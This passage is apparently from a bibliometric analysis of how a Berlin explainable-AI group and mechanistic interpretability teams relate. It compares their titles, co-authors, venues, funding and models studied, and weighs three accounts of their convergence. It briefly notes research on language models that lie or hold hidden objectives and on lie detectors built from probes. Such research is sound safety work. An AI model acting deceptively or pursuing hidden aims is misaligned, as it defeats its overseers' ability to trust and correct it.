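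| Year | Papers | "Explain", "explanation" or "XAI" | "Circuit" | "Mechanistic" | Subject is dishonesty or hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CRP, DRSA, Ali and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | AttnLRP, PURE, CoSy, Biecek and Samek | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | Arras and colleagues, SemanticLens, FADE, PRISM, Eberle and colleagues, LRP-guided pruning, RelP, the atlas of attention heads, Circuit Insights, Panfilov and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
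| 2026 | ICON, von Klinski and colleagues, the transcoder paper on hidden objectives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"Explain" and related words became rarer in titles, and "circuit" became more common. "Mechanistic" appears in only one title, that of the SemanticLens paper. The word is also in PURE's abstract, and Circuit Insights mentions explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability together. The two papers on dishonesty and lying come closest in purpose to the work of mechanistic researchers, but their abstracts mention neither explainable AI nor mechanistic interpretability, and both papers are framed as work on AI safety.

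The wording of press pages changed less. Samek's profile at BIFOLD never uses "mechanistic", while six of its ten news items from 2022 to 2026 use "explainable AI" or "XAI". The two HHI announcements about the field's history and the XAI 2.0 award don't use "mechanistic" either.

The two groups rarely write papers together. Of the 20 papers, only RelP has a co-author, Nanda, from a mechanistic interpretability team at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint statement from the mechanistic interpretability side, has authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, but none of the first 21 lists a Berlin institution.

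The two sides now publish in more similar venues. The Berlin group published CRP and SemanticLens in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It published both position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning and the dishonesty study at another large machine learning conference. Sharkey's team also chose an academic journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. But Nanda's team announced its change of aims on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety.

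The funding acknowledgements in three papers offer little support for the incentive argument, though three papers are too few to rule it out. The German Research Foundation supported Samek's part of the RED and BLUE paper, and Poland's National Science Centre supported Biecek's. Some of Eberle's team did part of their work at a mathematics institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. Only RelP's acknowledgements include an organisation from the AI safety community, MATS.

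The two sides now study many of the same models. In nine of the 20 papers, Berlin researchers examined open language models that circuit researchers also commonly use, or close relatives of those models. Seven used a version of Llama, and six used Gemma. Laboratory teams can also look inside their own closed models, such as Claude, but outside researchers can't. Some of the difference in subject matter may therefore come from access, since a university group can't investigate why an unreleased model behaved badly in a company's tests.

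### What the three accounts predict

The three accounts lead to different expectations about these findings:

| Finding | Continuous research line | Change of label | Two lines meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, medicine and law remain the main stated purposes in Berlin | Expected | Expected | No prediction |
| "Mechanistic" is missing from press pages and from 19 of 20 titles | Expected | Not expected | No prediction |
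| Both sides use the same open models and sparse features | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Only one paper in 20 has a co-author from the large laboratories' mechanistic teams | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| MATS supported the first author of RelP | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Berlin researchers study lying and hidden objectives from 2025 | Partly expected | Not expected | Partly expected |
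| DeepMind's team turns to practical tasks | No prediction | No prediction | Partly expected |

The Berlin work on lying is the hardest case to classify. The group has spent years exposing models that are right for the wrong reasons, so the continuity account explains why it might test lie detectors in the same way, but not why it chose that subject. The meeting account explains shared tools better than shared aims, and the dishonesty and lie detector papers rely on linear probes, not on LRP or circuits. The group's interest in deception may have come from AI safety research in general rather than from mechanistic interpretability.

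DeepMind's change also only partly supports the view that the two sides met. Its new emphasis on practical benefit resembles the RED programme, but Nanda's team attributes the change to rapid AI progress and to the field's successes and failures, including the team's own disappointing results with autoencoders. The team also thanks nine people by name, including Casper, for making similar points earlier, and none of them belongs to the Berlin group.
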